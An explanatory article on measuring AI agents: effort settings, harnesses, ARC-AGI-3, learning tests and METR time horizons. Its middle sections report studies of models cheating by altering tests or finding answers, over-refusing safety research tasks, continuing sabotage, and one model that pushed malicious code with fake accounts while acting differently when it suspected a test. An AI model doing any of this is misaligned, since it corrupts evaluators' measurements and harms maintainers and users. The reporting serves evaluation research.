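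The amount of reasoning a model does before it acts can change its score substantially. Koc and colleagues ran twelve models at three effort levels each. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 29.8% at its lowest level to 48.9% at its highest, while the three leading models gained only 3 or 4 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell by 4.1 points, so an evaluator can't assume the highest setting gives the best score. A model that costs more to run may also score only slightly higher. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 61.4% at an estimated $0.19 per attempt, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 62.5% at $1.10.

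How much effort to put into raising a model's score depends on what the score is meant to show. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, wants to know whether people could misuse a model for cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, since a score with the filters on could understate what the model can do. The joinery owner, by contrast, has little use for a score that the vendor's engineers reached after two weeks of tuning if the firm will run the product with its default settings.

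### How much the harness matters

ShellBench tested its twelve models in five harnesses, with one pairing left out. The three leading models had these average success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Pi | OpenClaw | Codex | Hermes | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 53.2 |

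Astra leads Fable by 4.3 points in the Pi harness and trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code. The lead in Pi is weak evidence by itself, because with 100 tasks each score has a standard error of about four points. The change of nearly 12 points in the gap between the models is much harder to explain by chance, since both models did the same tasks in both harnesses.

The fact that Anthropic makes both Fable and Claude Code probably doesn't explain the reversal, because Fable did best in Hermes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly below its own average in Claude Code. OpenAI's three models worked differently in Claude Code, making between 144% and 184% more tool calls than they averaged across harnesses. The study can't isolate why they did worse there, because switching harnesses changed the instructions, tools and software all at once.

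Koc and colleagues also report that harness choice had little effect overall. Averaged over models, scores for the five harnesses ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%, and the choice of harness explained only 0.4% of the variation in scores. Both findings hold because an average over models hides cases where a harness helps one model and hurts another, and because the twelve models' scores varied so widely, from 18.8% to 62.5%, that any other source of variation looks small. Among the five best models, the harness explained 16.5% of the variation. The harness therefore matters mainly to a buyer choosing among the leading models, rather than between a strong model and a weak one.

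Some harnesses include ready-made recipes for common chores, which can raise a score without showing how well the model handles unfamiliar work. On MacAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of tasks at the first attempt in OpenClaw, which has a library of such recipes, but 39.2% when it had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. With those basic controls it fell behind GPT-5.4, which scored 58.4%. On tasks that matched an OpenClaw recipe, Claude reached 89.4%. On tasks without one, Help Net Security reports, most models did worse in OpenClaw than with the basic controls. The joinery's accounting program is new, so nobody is likely to have written recipes for it. The owner should ask for the vendor's score on tasks that its recipes don't cover.

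Evaluators who compare models can give them all the same harness or let each use its developer's own. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's harness and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's. In a common harness, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.4%. The order changed, although both gaps are within the margins of error. A common harness may happen to suit one model better, and developers' own harnesses are closer to what customers get.

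### Cheating

An agent can pass a task without doing it, for example by finding the answer file or altering the test. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that the evaluator's intent is what matters for measurement, so a shortcut the evaluator did not intend invalidates the result even if no written rule forbids it. Shortcuts also disadvantage models that do the task as intended. In a case NIST cites, models' performance fell by about 15% when the testing firm Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks.

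Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In early December 2026 the safety startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were each at 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UK AISI had looked for cheating in its ordinary cybersecurity tests that July. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI's rates are lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

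A cheating rate can't simply be subtracted from a benchmark score. Suppose an agent can honestly solve 60% of the accounting tasks and cheats successfully on 10%. It scores 70% if it cheats only on tasks it would otherwise have failed, but 60% if it cheats only on tasks it could have solved. Gray Swan's rates are also specific to its scenarios, and other tests may offer fewer loopholes or better hidden ones.

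Evaluators look for cheating by reading transcripts, usually with a model doing the first pass and people checking what it flags. They can also run extra tests the agent never had access to, or check whether it changed files it had no reason to touch. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared such methods on programming problems. A model acting as judge worked very well in clear cases, and extra tests added little. Asking the agent about its own conduct is less reliable, since models in UK AISI's study described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

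Once evaluators find a cheating run, they have to decide how to count it. Marking it as a failure keeps it from inflating the score but may underrate the agent, which might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. Closing the loophole and running the task again takes longer but shows whether the agent can solve it honestly.

### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A benchmark normally counts a refusal as a failure, although an agent that declines to open a payroll file may be able to process it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused tasks related to AI safety research. UK AISI later reported that two later Claude models almost never refused such tasks. If a safety research benchmark had included all four models, some of the apparent progress in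 skill would have been a change in willingness. The distinction matters less to a buyer, because the job is left undone in either case.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to identify because it can look exactly like inability. The nearest evidence comes from a UK AISI test of whether models would continue sabotage of research work that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. These results show that some models will sometimes work against a task, but they are not evidence that models hide their abilities in capability tests.

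### Awareness of being tested

A model may behave differently when it identifies a situation as a possible test than it does in ordinary use. The best recent evidence is an accident during a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a simulated character.

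In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation and added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person. Even with 16 pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 attacked in every run, although it said when asked separately that an attack would harm a real person. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

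Newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they also said more often that they might be in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the improvement in Opus 5.5, since models that suspected a test of their conduct generally didn't attack. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to be trusted. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from awareness of the test.

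How often a model recognises a test is a separate question from how much this recognition changes its behaviour. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Tools that examine the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether awareness of a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

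This evidence is about models' conduct, and its bearing on capability scores is less clear. An agent might check its sums more carefully in a test than in an ordinary month, or less carefully because it treats the books as fictional. The joinery owner could find out by having the agent close a past month from the firm's real records and comparing the result with its score on the vendor's invented records.

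### What a report should disclose

The blogger msukhareva argues that a sentence giving only a model and its score on a benchmark tells the reader nothing, and that it should also name the harness and the effort level. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench in its developer's harness and 85.0 in an outside tester's. A reader who wants to interpret a score or repeat the test needs more than that:

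- the exact versions of the model and harness, with the tools, instructions and any ready-made recipes
- the effort setting and the limits on tokens, time and cost
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average, a best-of-several or an every-time rate
- how the evaluators tuned the agent, and whether they did so on separate tasks
- which safety filters were on, and whether anyone helped the agent during a run
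- how the evaluators looked for cheating, and how they counted cheating runs and refusals
- any signs that the model suspected a test

Transcripts let outsiders check these statements. The web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) published all 792 runs of its evaluation, with every command, code change and verdict. Transcripts also show how agents fail. When Claude Fable 5 failed, it had usually worked in the wrong part of the code, whereas the GPT-5.6 models had mostly found the right files but repaired them incorrectly. Each model failed only a few times, so this pattern is tentative. If it holds, reviewers should look for different mistakes from the two kinds of agent.

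## Measuring how well a system learns something new

Suppose a joinery firm uses an accounting program too new for any agent to have practised on. An agent might still close the books well in its first month, either because it works out the program's rules on the job or because the program resembles older ones in its training data. Its test score would be the same in both cases. An evaluator can tell them apart when the program's maker changes how it handles customer deposits, because the agent then has to drop an old rule and learn a new one.

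### Having a skill and acquiring one

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, built a theory of measurement on this distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that a high score on a task known in advance is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach it by building in knowledge of the task or by training on unlimited data. Skill is the product of a learning process, and he proposes measuring the process instead. His measure, skill-acquisition efficiency, is how much skill a system gains on tasks that involve something new, relative to what it already knew and the experience it had. In simplified form:

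learning efficiency = average over tasks of [(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Skill is how well the system handles new cases after practice. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that neither the practice cases nor the system's starting knowledge supplies. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system has before practice. Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during practice and has not already absorbed. The full formula also weights each task by its value to the evaluator.

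Chollet defines these quantities by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that closes the joinery's books is 1,000 bits long, but a programmer who could reuse parts of the agent would need only 300 bits. The agent's prior knowledge is then 0.7. If it gains 0.1 of experience, faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.2 and reaches a skill of 0.8, its efficiency is 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.2. A second agent reaches the same skill with prior knowledge of 0.1, experience of 0.3 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Its efficiency is 1.2, six times as high. Prior knowledge lowers efficiency in two ways, because it increases the denominator and reduces the generalisation difficulty in the numerator.

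No general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate the formula for a real agent. Chollet presents it as one useful definition among many, and it mainly helps in designing tests. For example, he recommends choosing a skill level that all the learners can reach and comparing how much experience each one needed to reach it.

### Whose knowledge counts, and what is new

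People also start with knowledge, so Chollet proposes using only tasks that rely on what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, a set of assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry that humans seem to be born with. He adds that systems with more extensive knowledge should not take such a test. Applied strictly, this rule excludes every large language model, since all of them were trained on far more text than any person could read.

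Knowing how puzzles and video games usually work probably helps on many abstract tasks, so we can't assume that extra knowledge is useless on the test and therefore harmless. Adult test-takers have some of this knowledge too. It can also mislead. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a model that mistook an unfamiliar game for the arcade game Breakout.

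Knowledge is harder to separate from learning ability. Chollet wants to control for knowledge of the world but not for knowledge of how to learn, since that is part of what he is trying to measure. He concedes that the boundary between the two is fluid. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of games until it habitually tries each control once before making a plan. Evaluators could disagree about whether the model has learned a better learning strategy or has been prepared for the test.

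Whether a task is new also depends on the system taking it. Chollet asks for tasks that are new to the system's developers as well, because they can build their own knowledge of a task into the system. Outsiders can seldom verify what developers knew, but they can more easily check that a test's tasks differ from one another. For its latest benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, considers two games too alike if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions took 400 and 600 lines, the limit for a joint solution would be 500 lines. This check rules out near-duplicates within the benchmark, but a game that passes could still resemble thousands in a developer's private training data.

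*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises a more general objection. It doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. The joinery owner can leave that question open, because the vendor claims only that the agent can learn unfamiliar software.

### From grid puzzles to games

With his 2019 paper, Chollet released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The test-taker has to infer the rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people took about 30 seconds on an average puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released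 in March 2025, combined several rules in one puzzle and raised the average time to about 300 seconds.

Both versions are open to a less direct form of memorisation. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers with software, and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The Foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are ARC's colour codes, which the prompt had not mentioned. This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but it doesn't show how much that raised the model's score. The best general models now score about 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

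ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. In the game cd82, the player has to rotate a container and pour paint from it to copy a target picture. A newcomer has to find out by experiment what turns, what pours and what the picture is for. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

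The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time:

1. For each level the agent completes, count its actions. Reasoning and other internal steps don't count.
2. Find the human baseline, which is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. Ten people tried each game.
3. Divide the baseline by the agent's count and square the result. A level can earn at most 115%, and an unfinished level earns nothing.
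4. Average the levels of a game, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice, and so on.
5. Cap the result at the weighted share of levels completed.
6. Average over all the games.

Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels. It matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions as people on levels 2 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 100%, 25% and 0%. The weighted average is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 100 + 4 × 25 + 5 × 0) / 15, or 36.7%. The cap is 10/15, or 66.7%, so it has no effect here. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit in step 3 before squaring, which would allow 132%. But the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, as does *VISTA* (2026), a study of a harness for these games.)

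Squaring penalises blind trial and error. StochasticGoose, the program that won a 2025 preview contest with 12.58%, searched through actions that changed the screen. This approach did much worse once the organisers scored action efficiency, for reasons its developer explained to the interviewer Tim Scarfe. But squaring also makes scores harder to interpret. An agent that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that completes the first two of five levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores 20%.

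The human comparison also needs care, because the Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's contest, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. In Chollet's formula, however, the number of actions is a proxy only for experience. The score doesn't account for prior knowledge, so how well it measures learning depends on the games being new to the agent.

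### The rise in 2026

At launch, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation has since changed the scoring rule, which originally used the second-best human as the baseline and gave no credit for beating that baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives launch scores under the original rule. Those were also below 1%, so the rule change can't account for later results.

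| Model | Date (2026) | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | |

The standard set-up gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it chooses. The adapted set-up also uses the memory features that the model's developer provides. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports the 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and quotes ARC Prize's two figures for GPT-6.2 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, without naming the set-up. The 100% is GPT-6.2's adapted score, so Fable's figure is probably an adapted score too.

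Fable's lead of nearly nine points in the standard set-up is uncertain. ARC Prize tests such models on 55 semi-private games, which it shows only to the companies whose models it tests. With so few games, the standard error of the gap could be as large as eight points.

The top models learn these games in few actions, but running them is expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. The human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses.

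### Why the scores rose

Models may have become better learners. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and plans. But an agent might need few actions either because it learns a lot from each move or because it already knows how such games tend to work. The Foundation also estimates the fewest actions that a player who knew the rules from the start would need. Comparing an agent's first attempt with this figure would show how much it explored.

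Opus 5 may also have been trained on similar games. It was the first Claude model whose developers could have known the format of ARC-AGI-3, and its score was about four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

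Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Kamradt is right that two games can't settle the question. But the agent stated the rules before making a move, which is stronger evidence of such training because it had no experience of that game to learn from.

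Preparing a system for one kind of game can help it do well on new games of that kind without removing the need to learn. Entries to the ARC Prize contest are built for its games and run offline on open-source software. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a system from Tufa Labs won the games track in December with 72.56%. The runner-up finished 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. These scores aren't directly comparable with Fable's 79% because the contest uses a different private set. The games were still new to the winning system, and the Foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

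The harness also matters, especially because memory is part of learning. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted its oldest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers general settings of this kind fair, but not settings made for the benchmark.

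That distinction is sensible. A bookkeeper who forgot each morning what the program had done the day before would also look like a slow learner, and restoring that memory supplies no answers. Harnesses built around particular games are different. In one test reported in *ARC-AGI-3*, a harness developed on three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on another game but left it at 0% on BP35, a different public game. Memory settings can't explain the whole rise in scores, because scores in the standard set-up went from under 1% to 79%. Part of that gain may come from models writing better notes for themselves.

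Some of the early failures may have had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although its preview version had scored 0.4% on the official test, and people no longer finished in fewer steps. The rebuilt games only approximate the originals, whose logic is partly spatial, and the official score comes from harder private games. Even so, the result suggests that reading the grid was a large part of the difficulty. The Foundation disagrees, citing the 97.1% result as proof that models can perceive the games well enough. But the harness in that test let the model write code to process the grids, which may have solved the perception problem.

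Several comparisons would help to separate these explanations:

- To measure the effect of memory, run one model on the same games with its memory features on and off.
- To measure the effect of perception, present the same rules as grids and as text.
- To detect training on the genre, test older and newer models on learning tasks in a format that no developer has had reason to train on. If the newer models gain much less there than on ARC-AGI-3, their improvement is narrow.
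- To detect prior knowledge of particular rules, build pairs of games that are equally complex, one with familiar mechanics and one with unfamiliar ones.

Developers could run a more direct test by training two copies of a model, one with game data and one without. Models appear to have become much better at working out the rules of short games, but how far this extends to other kinds of learning is uncertain. ARC Prize itself says that the benchmark has a narrow format with fixed rules and goals, and that saturating it doesn't prove general intelligence.

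### Learning from a supplied text

Testing whether a model can learn from a text requires a text whose contents the model doesn't already know. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses a grammar of Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Models received the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, and then translated new sentences. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, on a scale based on matching strings of characters. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

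A model can pass this test without learning any grammar. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2025) separated the book's explanations from its translated examples and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. The models still learned something from the book, but the result doesn't support the claim that they can read a rule and apply it.

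*CL-bench* (Dou and colleagues, 2026) tests learning from text more broadly, with 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents such as invented legal systems and manuals for unfamiliar products. Experts wrote the material to contain knowledge that models wouldn't have from training. GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the documents and 23.7% with them, the best result among ten models. An answer has to meet every criterion to count, and these models are now about a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. Testing a model without the documents is still a good way to show that success depends on reading them.

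For the joinery's program, an evaluator could run four versions of the test: without the manual, with the manual, with the manual but without its worked examples, and with both the manual and the program altered. In the altered version, the program might post customer deposits as income until somebody reclassifies them. If the agent does well with the real manual but keeps treating deposits as a liability in the altered version, it is probably relying on what it already knew.

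### Learning across tasks

An agent that closes a company's books every month should do better in June because of what it learned in March. Chollet's formula leaves out this carryover between tasks for simplicity. It assumes that the learner starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, though Chollet notes that it could be extended to lifelong learning. ARC-AGI-3 tests carryover on a short scale, between the levels of a game. As *VISTA* explains, the levels share mechanics but add new objects and constraints, so the agent has to retain what it inferred earlier and keep revising it.

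The ordinary score doesn't isolate that carry-over. An agent might solve level 4 because of what it learned on levels 1 to 3, or because it could have solved level 4 on its own. To find out, an evaluator would compare a copy of the agent that starts at level 4 with one that plays from the beginning. OpenAI's comparison of memory settings comes close to this test, but the change in settings also helped the model remember earlier moves within a level, so the gain of 25 points isn't all transfer from one level to the next.

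The order of tasks can also affect what a system learns. If an agent sees ten tidy sets of accounts before a messy one, it may learn from the tidy ones to trust every invoice. Evaluators can vary the order between runs, and can repeat a few early tasks at the end to check whether later lessons have displaced earlier ones.

### A learning test for the joinery's agent

Suppose the evaluator has two agents, ten practice files with corrections, and enough other files for several tests of 200 tasks each. Both agents reach 80% after practice. Their results along the way look like this:

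| Practice files completed | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 20% |
| 1 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 77% | 60% |
| 5 | 79% | 73% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |

Testing the agents only after practice doesn't distinguish them, but the learning curve shows that B gained 60 points and A gained five. With 200 independent tasks per test, the margin of error on A's gain is about eight points, so A may have learned nothing.

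**The test before practice** sets the starting point. It should include clear instructions about where answers go. If an agent scores 20% only because its answers are in the wrong format, its score will jump after one file even though it hasn't learned any accounting. The agent should get no corrections during a test. An even better method, possible with agents but not with people, is to save a copy at each stage and test the copy, so that the original learns nothing from being tested.

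The learning curve needs a control. For each agent, the evaluator should test a copy and wipe its memory after every file. The copy's score should stay near where it started. If it also rises, the later tests were easier. The evaluator should also repeat the whole sequence with different practice files, because one lucky choice of files can make an agent look like a fast learner.

A's flat curve doesn't prove that it learns slowly, since it had less to learn. The evaluator can give it something new to learn by **altering the rules**, for example by changing the program so that accruals no longer reverse automatically the following month, then giving both agents two more practice files. If A's score drops to 50% and stays there, its high starting score came from knowledge that it can't easily revise. If the score recovers within the two files, A is both well prepared and quick to learn.

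**A transfer test** moves the agents to a second unfamiliar program and compares each practised agent with a fresh copy that has never used the first program. If the fresh copy of B needs ten files to reach 80% on the second program and the practised copy needs four, the earlier practice saved six files. Practice can also hurt, for example if B keeps looking for a button that only the first program has.

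In **a retention test**, the agent returns to the first program later. Time alone doesn't change an agent's stored notes, but other work can crowd them out, so the evaluator should have the agent close thirty other firms' books in between. The evaluator then measures how much the agent lost by counting the practice files it needs to get back to 80%. The vendor should repeat this test whenever it replaces the underlying model, because a new model may misread notes that the old one wrote for itself.

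## Measuring difficulty by the time a task takes people

An agent that can close an ordinary month's books may still fail at a harder job, such as reconstructing a year of neglected records. An evaluator can put both jobs on one scale by timing skilled people on many tasks and finding the task length at which the agent starts to fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed this measure, called the time horizon. Its chart of time horizons against release dates is now one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, partly because most people understand an hour of work more easily than a point on an index.

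### From timed people to a time horizon

METR calculates an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, as follows:

1. Assemble tasks of very different lengths. METR's results for early 2026 come from a suite called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours, and software scores all of them.
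2. Time skilled people. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two hours.
3. Run the agent on every task several times and record each attempt as a pass or a fail.
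4. Fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. Tasks from a large group of similar tasks count for less, so that near-duplicates don't dominate.
5. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

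Suppose an evaluator applies this method to accounting tasks and finds that the vendor's agent has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 1-hour task is three doublings shorter than 8 hours, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0.6 × 3), or about 86%, compared with 28% for a 24-hour task.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is about 1.39, and 1.39/0.6 is 2.3 doublings. Halving 8 hours 2.3 times gives about 1.6 hours. (METR's formula uses natural logarithms, which turns the slope of 0.6 into 0.87 but gives the same predictions.)

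### What the number does not mean

An 8-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by the time it takes people, not by how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. By the same rule, closing the books for twelve ordinary months is not one long task. Finding and correcting an error that has distorted every month since January could be, because each correction changes what the next month's records should look like.

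An 8-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can do a person's full day of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a bookkeeper's day includes calls to suppliers and poorly defined questions. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse under holistic scoring than under automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents had a success rate of only 46% on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours.

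A horizon also applies only to the field it was measured in. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so the vendor can't use its agent's horizon on software tasks as evidence of how well the agent does bookkeeping.

### Whose time counts

Suppose the joinery's own bookkeeper closes a month in two hours, while an equally skilled temp who has never seen the firm's files needs six. If the agent has an eight-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, its predicted chance of success is 77% if the close counts as a two-hour task, but 56% if it counts as a six-hour task. The owner should use the figure that matches the kind of person the evaluator timed.

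METR's contractors come to each task with little or no background, so their times probably exceed those of professionals who do similar work every day. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that the gap can be as much as tenfold.

METR measures a task's length by averaging only the times of people who finish it. If one person finishes a task in two hours and three others give up after five hours, it counts as a two-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

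In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error in these times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the horizons would still grow by the same factor from one model to the next.

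An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose the people who complete 16-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who complete one-hour tasks. Someone from the slower group would need 32 hours for the longer tasks, so progress from one hour to 16 hours would be five doublings instead of four. The true doubling time would be 20% shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

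### Running out of long tasks

To find where an agent's success falls to 50%, evaluators need enough tasks that it fails. METR's first suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and TH1.1 raised the number to 31. This lowered the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only five of the 31 tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the lengths of the rest.

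The improvement didn't last. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few tasks to set an upper limit on the estimate. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

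Near the edge of the suite, the result also depends more on how the analyst fits the curve. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon in several ways:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
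| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, surprisingly, improving the model's results on easy tasks lowers its 50% horizon. A steep curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. The shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

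The adjustment for errors accounts for inaccurate task lengths. Barry estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of METR's own estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are therefore probably too high. Barry's correction is very uncertain, and the true reduction for leading models could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

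The estimate drops on private tasks almost entirely because they exclude a handful of public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry considers the scores legitimate. A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot, and Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. All five figures are within the published interval, so the interval summarizes the evidence better than "12 hours".

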